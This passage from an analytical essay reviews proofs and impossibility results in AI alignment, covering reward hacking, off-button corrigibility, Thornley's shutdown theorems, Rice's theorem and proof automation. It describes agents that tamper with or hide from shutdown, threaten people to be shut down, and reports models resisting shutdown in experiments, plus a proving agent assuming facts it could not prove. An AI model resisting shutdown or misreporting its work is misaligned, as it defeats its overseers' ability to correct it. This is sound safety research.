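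The proof relies on a policy's value being a weighted sum. Each policy has a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less if the developer discounts them. The policy's value is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by its reward. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change to the list raises the value under one and lowers it under the other, as the change to the attic and kitchen did. In an open set of policies, the policy that results from a small enough change is always available.

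Considering only policies with nearly the best proxy score, or only those that are almost deterministic, doesn't help, since each of these sets also contains an open set. For a finite set of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition they had missed, that the policies' lists must not all lie on one line.

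Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the difference is tiny or training would never produce either policy. The definition also counts policies that do a great deal of good but score low on the proxy, although they note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". But the theorem shows only that optimising such a reward could make things worse.

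*Correlated Proxies* (2024) drops the requirement that the proxy never rank two policies in the wrong order. It compares the AI with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Such a proxy is hackable if fully optimising it gives a lower true reward than the base policy. In the cleaning example, a base policy that cleans each room half the time earns a true reward of 1.5. The best policy for the two-room proxy always cleans the attic and the bedroom, which earns at least 2, so the proxy is not hackable under this definition.

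The looser definition allows positive results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxies are not hackable in this sense. Because the definition is looser, the proof guarantees only that the AI does no worse than the base policy.

World models have the same weakness as proxies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. This is nearly unavoidable on large sets of policies, unless the model ranks all of them correctly or gives them all the same value. For world models, even restricting the policies to a finite set doesn't avoid the problem in general. The paper therefore allows a small tolerance and derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how far ahead an AI can plan before the model's errors might exceed that tolerance.

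### Indifference to the off button

A flawed specification would matter less if developers could always switch the system off and correct it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, studied a simple model of this. An agent acts, sees whether its programmers have pressed an off button, and acts again. It maximises the expected value of a utility function U, and they wanted a U that would make the agent

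1. shut down if someone presses the button;
2. not try to prevent a press;
3. not try to cause a press;
4. build other agents only if those also obey the button;
5. otherwise pursue its normal goal, U_N.

Simply rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't work. If the reward is less than the agent expects from carrying on, it gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button. If the reward is more, the agent gains by provoking people into pressing it.

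Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had proposed a way round this. He imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of trouble. A clever AI would try to control the guard or the detonator, unless it was indifferent to whether the explosion happened. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it receives a shutdown utility U_S plus compensation that depends on its first action a:

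f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The agent's expected utility is then E[U_N | no press, a] whether or not there is a press. It shuts down when it sees a press, and it won't sacrifice any of its normal goal to make a press more or less likely. This seems to be what the programmers wanted, but Soares and colleagues found two cases in which the design fails.

In one, the agent is writing software for construction machinery. Suppose that software that obeys the off button is worth 99 under the agent's normal goal and 0 after a shutdown. Software that ignores the button is slightly cheaper to write, so it is worth 100, but after a shutdown it is worth −1,000 because the machinery keeps going. The compensation for ignoring the button is 100 + 1,000, which leaves the agent with 100 whether or not the button is pressed. Software that obeys the button would leave it with only 99,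 so the agent writes the software that ignores it, and nobody can stop the machinery.

The problem is that the compensation subtracts U_S, so it grows as the shutdown gets worse. A LessWrong forum article, also called *Utility indifference*, discusses a related formula with the same feature and gives the rule "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

In the other case, a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But before the toss, it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. The arm doesn't affect the coin, but the formula compensates the agent as if it did.

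Soares and colleagues thought that the coin problem might be fixable by calculating expectations from what an action causes instead of what it makes likely. The machinery problem seemed harder because it comes from the compensation itself. It also exposes a conflict among the five requirements, because keeping new machines stoppable takes time and effort that the agent could otherwise spend on U_N. Nobody had specified how much it should give up.

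*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) drops the third requirement and proposes an AI that wants to be shut down. If such an AI gets control of its off button, it will press it, so an escape ends in shutdown instead of disaster. But as Soares and colleagues had pointed out, an AI that wants to be shut down and can't reach the button has a reason to threaten or harm people until they press it. The paper argues that this problem is less serious than it appears.

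### Thornley's three theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) covers a wider class of agents, including many that don't maximise a utility function. Thornley considers a moment when an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. He proves three theorems about agents whose preferences meet some ordinary-looking conditions.

| Subject | Conditions | Result |
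|---|---|---|
| Acting on a preference | Preferences don't depend on what else is on offer. Preferences are transitive. The agent looks at least one step ahead. It wants better chances of whatever it prefers. Moving probability between prospects it is indifferent between makes no difference to it. It doesn't mind tampering with the button as such. | If it prefers the button unpressed, it reliably tries to prevent a press. If it prefers the button pressed, it reliably tries to cause one. |
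| Having a preference | Preferences don't depend on what else is on offer, and are transitive and complete. | If it has no preference between X and Y, it prefers any improvement on X to Y. |
| Paying for a preference | As in the row above. It also cares only about its success at each step and when shutdown comes, and is patient enough to give up some success now for more later. | It will sometimes give up some success now to prevent or cause a press later. |

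In the first theorem, the agent's choice affects only the probability of a press. Preferences are transitive if an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. They are complete if, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. Its run may be short or long and yield from 0 to 5 facts, and between runs of equal length it prefers the one with more facts. Suppose it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three. It must then prefer a long run with four facts to the short run with three. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run. Such an agent will often have a reason to tamper with the shutdown button.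 If it would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, it will even give up the 50 to avoid being shut down before the second step.

A developer who wants an agent to leave the button alone has to break at least one of the conditions. An obvious choice is to train the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident that this had worked, because tampering has no simple definition. An agent could hide its behaviour, offer misleading arguments or build a decoy button. If developers penalise each trick they think of, the agent may learn to avoid only those tricks.

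Thornley thinks completeness may be a better condition to drop. The agent could prefer five facts to four in runs of equal length but have no preference between any short run and any long one. If it were indifferent between two runs, adding a fact to one would make it prefer that one, so this lack of preference is not indifference. The agent can then have no preference in any of the 36 pairs and still have a reason to do its job well for however long it runs. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing how AI agents respond to shutdown, cites two 2025 papers in which Thornley developed this approach. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses incomplete preferences. It treats each act as a shutdown instruction paired with everything else, and requires that preferences about one not depend on the other.

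Dropping completeness removes the agent's reason to tamper, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent won't. If the agent has no preference among preventing a press, causing one and leaving the button alone, it might do any of them. A guarantee would need a further proof and a way to train agents to have such preferences.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions how much the theorems show about catastrophic risk. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. He concludes that an agent's preference before a request need not determine what it does afterwards. Thorstad also argues that the proposed remedies make agents perform worse.

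Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt asked them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Resistance in GPT-5 and o3 therefore depended on what the prompt asked for. Nothing harmful was at stake in the task, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would behave when shutdown mattered.

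### What Rice's theorem rules out

The proofs about rewards and off buttons concern what an AI system should be made to want. There are also proofs about what a verifier can do. The best known is Rice's theorem, published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how someone wrote it:

if some programs have the property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

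Take the property "never prints the password". The argument is short:

1. Suppose a checker could always decide whether a program has this property.
2. Take any program Q, and write a new program that runs Q with its output hidden and then prints the password.
3. The new program prints the password exactly when Q finishes.
4. The checker could therefore determine, for every Q, whether Q ever finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no program can do that.

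The theorem applies to checkers that must decide every case. It doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, such as seL4 or lean-zip, or a sound checker that sometimes returns "unknown".

### A claim that nobody can certify alignment

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Ayushi Agarwal (2026) uses Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure for certifying AI systems can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, and a complete one never rejects an aligned system. A tractable one has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

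One part of the argument is that a sound and complete procedure can't be tractable. For architectures that can run any program, this follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal notes that the language models people use have limited context and precision, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. For ordinary ReLU networks, the argument relies on the NP-completeness of verification, which rules out a sound, complete and tractable procedure if NP-complete problems have no fast algorithm.

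The other part is meant to show that a sound and tractable procedure can't be complete, however easy the computation is. A tractable procedure can try only finitely many inputs. Some aligned system and some misaligned one will give the same outputs on all of them, so the procedure has to treat both alike. This argument is correct for a tester who sees only outputs, but Agarwal's definition gives the system itself to the verifier, which can therefore read its weights.

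In Agarwal's own example, a classifier takes a number between 0 and 1, outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A finite set of tests may not distinguish a threshold of 0.04 from one of 0.06. Anyone who can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05, and that procedure is sound, complete and very fast.

The paper's experiment also shows the advantage of reading the weights. Agarwal trained a network with 32 ReLUs to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. Interval arithmetic certified up to 49 per cent of the square without testing its infinitely many inputs one by one. The bounds were too loose to certify larger areas. Agarwal treats this failure as confirmation of the theorem, but cutting the square into smaller pieces would tighten the bounds.

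The paper's two parts use the definition of alignment very differently. In the part about computation, one could replace "aligned" with any property that is hard to verify, including one unrelated to people. The part about testing assumes that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system behave identically on those inputs. The conclusion about testers follows almost immediately from that assumption.

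Developers also don't need the verifier to be complete. If it is sound but rejects some safe systems, they have to change those systems until it accepts one. This may take a lot of work, but it isn't dangerous.

### The cost of getting everyone to agree

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, a paper from the AAAI conference, defines alignment as agreement. N agents, some human and some artificial, exchange messages about M objectives. They count as aligned when, with high probability, any two of them give estimates within ε of each other for every objective. Nayebi proves that in the worst case any method has to exchange at least some constant times

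M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, no matter how much computing power the agents have. He concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable".

The formula alone doesn't support such a strong conclusion. With 100 objectives, 1,000 agents and ε at 0.01, it gives about 660 million bits if we ignore the constant. That is about 83 megabytes, the size of a few minutes of video. The communication required becomes impractical if M is astronomically large. It can also become impractical for a narrower class of methods, in which single messages change beliefs only gradually and the agents first bring their starting beliefs into line, because the bound for those methods also grows with the number of possible states of the world, which can be enormous. Nayebi also describes methods by which the agents do reach agreement, so his result shows that agreement requires a minimum amount of communication,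 not that it is impossible.

Nayebi's definition matters at least as much as his mathematics. The agents all share the same M scoring functions and differ only in their beliefs about the world, so the model leaves out disagreement about what is good. Agents can also agree and all be wrong, and a system can be safe without agreeing with everyone about everything, as the server room's cooling system is. The proof does rule out an efficient method that always gets everyone to agree on everything, and Nayebi sensibly recommends settling on a short list of objectives.

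### Designing around a negative proof

Omohundro answers arguments from Rice's theorem by saying that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary programs, because they can design systems they are able to verify, as the seL4 team did. The same reply works against arguments from NP-completeness. But nobody yet knows how to design a capable language model this way, so for now the reply applies mainly to the ordinary software around the model.

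Choosing a system that is easier to verify doesn't solve the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found, because that system still can't determine whether Ann wants to get up. A developer can get around Rice's theorem by choosing a different program and then confirm with a proof that the choice worked, but getting around Armstrong and Mindermann's result requires an assumption about people that no proof or amount of observation can confirm.

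A negative proof can save a lot of work because it rules out every design that meets its conditions, including designs nobody has thought of yet. Its conditions also give developers a list of things to change. Under Thornley's theorems, for instance, looking for a better set of complete and transitive preferences is futile unless developers break some other condition. But breaking a condition doesn't guarantee success. Thornley notes that the compensation in Armstrong's scheme breaks a condition of all three theorems by making an agent's preferences depend on what else is on offer, yet that agent still builds the arm.

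## Whether attempting proofs helps to find the right property

Like an impossibility proof, a failed attempt to prove that a system is safe can show developers what to change. Work on the seL4 proof led to some 300 changes in the kernel's specification, so the team couldn't have finished the specification before starting the proof. If alignment is like this, it makes little sense to ask whether specifying the property or proving it is harder, because work on one changes the other.

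However, the seL4 team had a first version to correct. When one researcher published an online defence of theorems as a route to safe AI, a commenter replied that nobody knows which theorems to prove, and that formulating the right one is probably harder than proving it. The researcher disagreed and claimed to have a good idea of what to look for, but had not yet formulated any theorems, which somewhat supports the commenter's view.

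The author's method was to start from the weakest assumptions that describe our universe, derive results from them, and test those results by experiment before building further theorems on them. One example was a family of rational choice theorems, which assume that an agent can rank all its options and that its preferences never change. People don't meet these conditions, so the theorems don't apply to them, but the conditions at least show where the mismatch is. Thornley changes the first assumption by suggesting that an agent's preferences could be incomplete.

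### Proofs as evidence of understanding

In *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019*, a forum discussion, one participant considered whether it would be irresponsible to build powerful AI without something close to a proof that it will be beneficial, and was unsure. The participant rejected the separate claim that catastrophe is nearly inevitable without such a proof.

Someone else defended the claim about catastrophe by arguing that a proof is mainly evidence of understanding, rather than something that would itself prevent a catastrophe. On this view, people who can't prove that a system is safe probably don't understand it well enough to predict whether it is. People prove a sorting program correct by using some insight into what "sorted" means, such as that it comes down to comparing pairs of numbers, rather than by checking every possible list. The program's designer needed much the same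 insight. Once researchers have the corresponding insights about alignment, the argument goes, a team of experts should be able to produce the proof in a year or two.

The participant who had rejected the claim replied that notions like "deception" may have no exact definition, even though people can reliably recognise extreme cases. Testing could then catch those cases even if nobody could produce a proof, so the lack of a proof would be weak evidence that nobody understood the system. Car makers and rocket engineers also rely heavily on crash tests and wind tunnels. The answer was that engineers start from an understanding of the system and use tests to catch what they missed. They can add a safety margin by making a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, but nobody knows what to double to make an AI system safer.

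That is a good argument for understanding, but understanding doesn't require a complete proof. Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is unproven, but the evidence for it is very strong. The commenter on the essay about theorems would be comfortable turning on an AI that is safe if and only if the conjecture is true, even without a proof. The hard part would be showing that the AI's safety depends on nothing else.

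### Mistakes that make a proof succeed

Whether an attempted proof exposes a mistake depends on the mistake.

| Mistake | Example | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| The property is too strong | Each number in a sorted list must be strictly less than the next | It fails, because some lists contain duplicates |
| An assumption is missing | Nobody has set a limit on the disturbance in the server room | It fails, because a large enough disturbance overheats the room |
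| The property is too weak | The output must be in ascending order, with no other condition | It succeeds, even for a program that returns an empty list |
| An assumption is false | The proof assumes a disturbance of at most 0.5, but the real one reaches 0.6 | It succeeds, and the room overheats |

A failed proof gives people a reason to look for a mistake, though the mistake may be in the program or their reasoning rather than in the property. But the mistakes more dangerous to a safety guarantee, such as weak properties and convenient assumptions, make the proof easier, so people who judge their progress by whether they have a proof will tend to drift towards them. This happens in theoretical research too. One complexity theorist complains that too many papers have theorems that are "really just what the best proof they can find achieves". But the same theorist obtained useful results about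 time and memory from a failed attempt to prove something else.

In alignment, Soares and colleagues' work on the off button is a good example of a useful failure. Holtman, who has also written about the problem, considers their criteria the paper's main historical contribution and describes the design that followed as a failed attempt to meet them. But the failure was also informative about the criteria, because the construction-machinery example showed that some of them conflict.

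A successful proof can also hide a mistake, as it did with Philipp's FrodoKEM code, where a valid proof gave no hint of the faulty encoding. The author of a later paper claimed to have proved the correctness of a "corrigibility safety layer" for AI agents. A critic objected that the theorem concerned a formal property, and that calling this property "corrigibility" could make readers think the author had proved something about the ordinary idea. In his own work on power-seeking, the critic writes POWER in capitals to distinguish the formal quantity from power in the usual sense. The author replied that his critics wanted one paper to settle corrigibility as they defined it, along with every other open problem. That may be fair, but both sides could accept the whole proof and still disagree about what it had established.

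People can also look for such mistakes by trying to prove something that ought to be false. If an assumption implies something plainly untrue of the world, for example, the assumption is false.

### A bridge without resonance

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raised the problem of false assumptions in a discussion with Kosoy. He asked her to imagine engineers who have never seen a bridge fall because of resonance, the build-up of movement when pushes arrive in rhythm with the bridge's own swing. They shouldn't be able to prove that a bridge that resonance could bring down is safe, because it isn't. So they will either prove nothing or rely on assumptions that don't hold in reality. Shah thinks the same is often true of properties that involve a complex real environment.

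Kosoy answered that resonance appears in the mathematics of even very simple vibrating objects, so the engineers could have discovered the danger by using a model. And if they had proved the bridge stable under every force within realistic limits, the proof would have covered resonance even if they had not heard of it.

Which of them is right depends on what the engineers put in their model. Let x be how far the bridge bends, F the force on it and k its stiffness. The simplest model is

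x = F/k.

Suppose the bridge can safely bend twice as far as the largest expected force would bend it in this model. The proof that it is safe takes one line. A better model includes the bridge's mass m and a friction term c:

m × acceleration + c × speed + k × x = F.

If friction is 1 per cent of what would stop the bridge from swinging back and forth, a rhythmic push can bend it about 50 times as far as a steady push of the same strength. Engineers who try to prove their safety limit from this equation will fail, and they will discover resonance when they look for the reason. If they use the simpler equation, the proof will succeed and they will have no reason to look for resonance.

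The simpler equation also implies that the bridge stops moving as soon as the load leaves it. Anyone who has felt a footbridge sway knows this is false, but the proof of safety gives nobody a reason to work out that consequence and compare it with a real bridge.

Kosoy accepts that assumptions are often false in applications. She proposes calculating how much a violation of an assumption would change the result, then using outside knowledge to check that the real violation is small enough. This works for the size of a force, which engineers can measure, but it helps less with a term that nobody thought to include.

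They also disagreed about how long to pursue a rigorous theory. Shah described two machines for judging whether 21 coin flips produced more heads than tails. One is easy to build but misreads each flip with probability 1 per cent. The other is perfect but has only a 50 per cent chance of being finished in time. The flawed machine gets the final answer right about 97 per cent of the time, because most misreadings don't change the majority. Relying on the perfect machine, and guessing if it isn't ready, gives the right answer 75 per cent of the time. Shah meant this only to show that an easier, less robust plan can be better, not as a realistic model of alignment, where one misreading might matter far more. Kosoy agreed that under time pressure it may be best to combine unrealistic models, data and informal reasoning. But she saw no reason to give up on realistic models so soon, since trying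 to build them would probably produce valuable insights anyway.

### From simple models to large ones

In a separate exchange with Kosoy, Hatfield-Dodds said that any plan to prove corrigibility properties of a system like MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is doomed. He also did not think that proofs about simpler approximations could provide reliable guarantees about large models with complex behaviour. He did consider it "absolutely necessary" to be able to state theorems about advanced AI, but not close to sufficient.

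Kosoy plans to go from theorems to a finished system in stages. Theoretical models would come first, then models that combine theory with experiment, then engineering, in which people track how the models differ from reality and make sure the differences are small or irrelevant. Many kinds of testing would follow, including formal verification, and at each stage people could go back to an earlier one. She also expects researchers to design AI systems that are easier to prove things about.

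A simple example shows what keeping track of the differences involves. Theorists often describe training as a smooth flow, although a computer carries it out in steps. Suppose training reduces a single number x, which starts at 1, and safety requires that x never become negative. In the smooth version x shrinks at a rate of 2x, so

x(t) = e^(−2t),

which is always positive. With steps of size h, each step instead replaces x with

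(1 − 2h) × x.

If h is 0.75, the first step takes x from 1 to −0.5. The proof about the smooth flow is valid but doesn't apply to the program people run. Someone who tries to prove the result for the steps will find that h must be at most ½, a condition that doesn't appear in the smooth version. If h is 0.01, x stays positive and within 0.004 of the smooth version at corresponding times, so the approximation is safe to use.

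Nobody has a comparable limit on how much a trained large language model can differ from a simple theory of it, so Hatfield-Dodds's doubt still stands. The small model is still useful because it gives a reason to check the step size in the large one.

In a later comment, Kosoy described what she would want before building a superintelligent AI based on her own theory. The theory would have to be much more developed, with its assumptions reduced to a simple core and tied to knowledge from physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology. Researchers would also have to build scaled-down models and study them with interpretability tools. She would wait for even stronger evidence unless other projects were about to build an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. She would support a global moratorium that also applied to her own group.

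### If a machine could prove anything

A good theorem prover would be most useful if somebody could state alignment, or part of it, as a mathematical problem. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, Bensinger (2022) invited questions about debates between Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and other researchers. One commenter asked about how to make sure that a trained system pursues the goal its developers trained it for. The commenter suggested that a powerful prover might solve this problem safely if someone could state it precisely, since the prover would not need to know anything about people or the universe.

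One reply tried to write down such a theorem. Let f be a program that takes a description of which actions lead to which outcomes, and returns an action. The theorem might require that

given a correct description of the world, f chooses the best possible action.

Such a program exists in theory, since f can compare every action and choose the best. Limiting its computing time would exclude that solution, but most of the work would still be in the description. Somebody would have to describe the world at a useful level of detail, calculate what follows from each action, and evaluate the results. Anyone who could do all this would have mostly solved alignment and probably wouldn't need the prover. Another reply used the example of an AI that makes two strawberries identical down to their cells without destroying the world. It said that anyone who could state that as a theorem would have done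 "250% of the work" of alignment.

The commenter accepted that much of the difficulty is in connecting actions to their value, but still hoped for a theorem about how to give a system any chosen goal, even a harmful one. Trying to state the theorem therefore clarified the problem before anyone attempted a proof.

Provers have become much better since then, as the 11-day proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows, but nobody has produced a statement of alignment for them to prove. So far the sceptical replies have held up. But strong provers make it easier to test a draft definition. A researcher can ask for a trivial program that satisfies the definition, which would suggest that it is too weak, or for a proof that no program satisfies it, which would show that it is too strong. A person still has to recognise that the trivial program isn't what anybody wanted.

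### Handing the proof to an AI

*Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Proof* (2026) criticises the view that correctness is the ultimate goal of a mathematical proof. If it were, automated systems that guarantee correctness would be the ideal provers. The paper's examples of successful mathematical reasoning include a formally incorrect proof. A safety guarantee needs a correct proof, but someone still looking for the right property may learn more from a flawed argument they understand than from a correct one they can't follow.

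This also weakens the 2019 argument that a proof is evidence of understanding. At the time, a difficult proof usually meant that some person understood the subject. If AI agents can write millions of lines of proof that nobody reads, a proof may be excellent evidence that the theorem is true but almost no evidence that its owners understand why. People can study the proof afterwards, but they may have little reason to. When Math Inc produced a 200,000-line formal proof of work by the mathematician Maryna Viazovska, it angered people who had spent years on a shared project to formalise the same work. One critic complained that the company had taken the prize and left no reward for turning its proof into something others could use.

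Experiments with AI agents give little support to the idea that writing a specification and a proof helps an AI system understand the requirement. Ma and colleagues found that doing so made little difference to bug repairs, and in Qian and colleagues' tests, a verifier's error messages rarely helped DeepSeek V3.2 meet a complete specification. These were short tasks, whereas the seL4 team spent years on one system and could change the specification when the proof exposed a problem.

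Delegating proofs to agents can also hide failures that people would have learned from, as when one of Philipp's agents assumed the facts it couldn't prove. Developers can reduce this risk by fixing the statement in advance, forbidding new assumptions, and requiring the agent to report where it got stuck. In the training example, the most useful thing an agent could report is that the proof works only if h is at most ½. Somebody would then have to read the report and find out how large the actual steps are.
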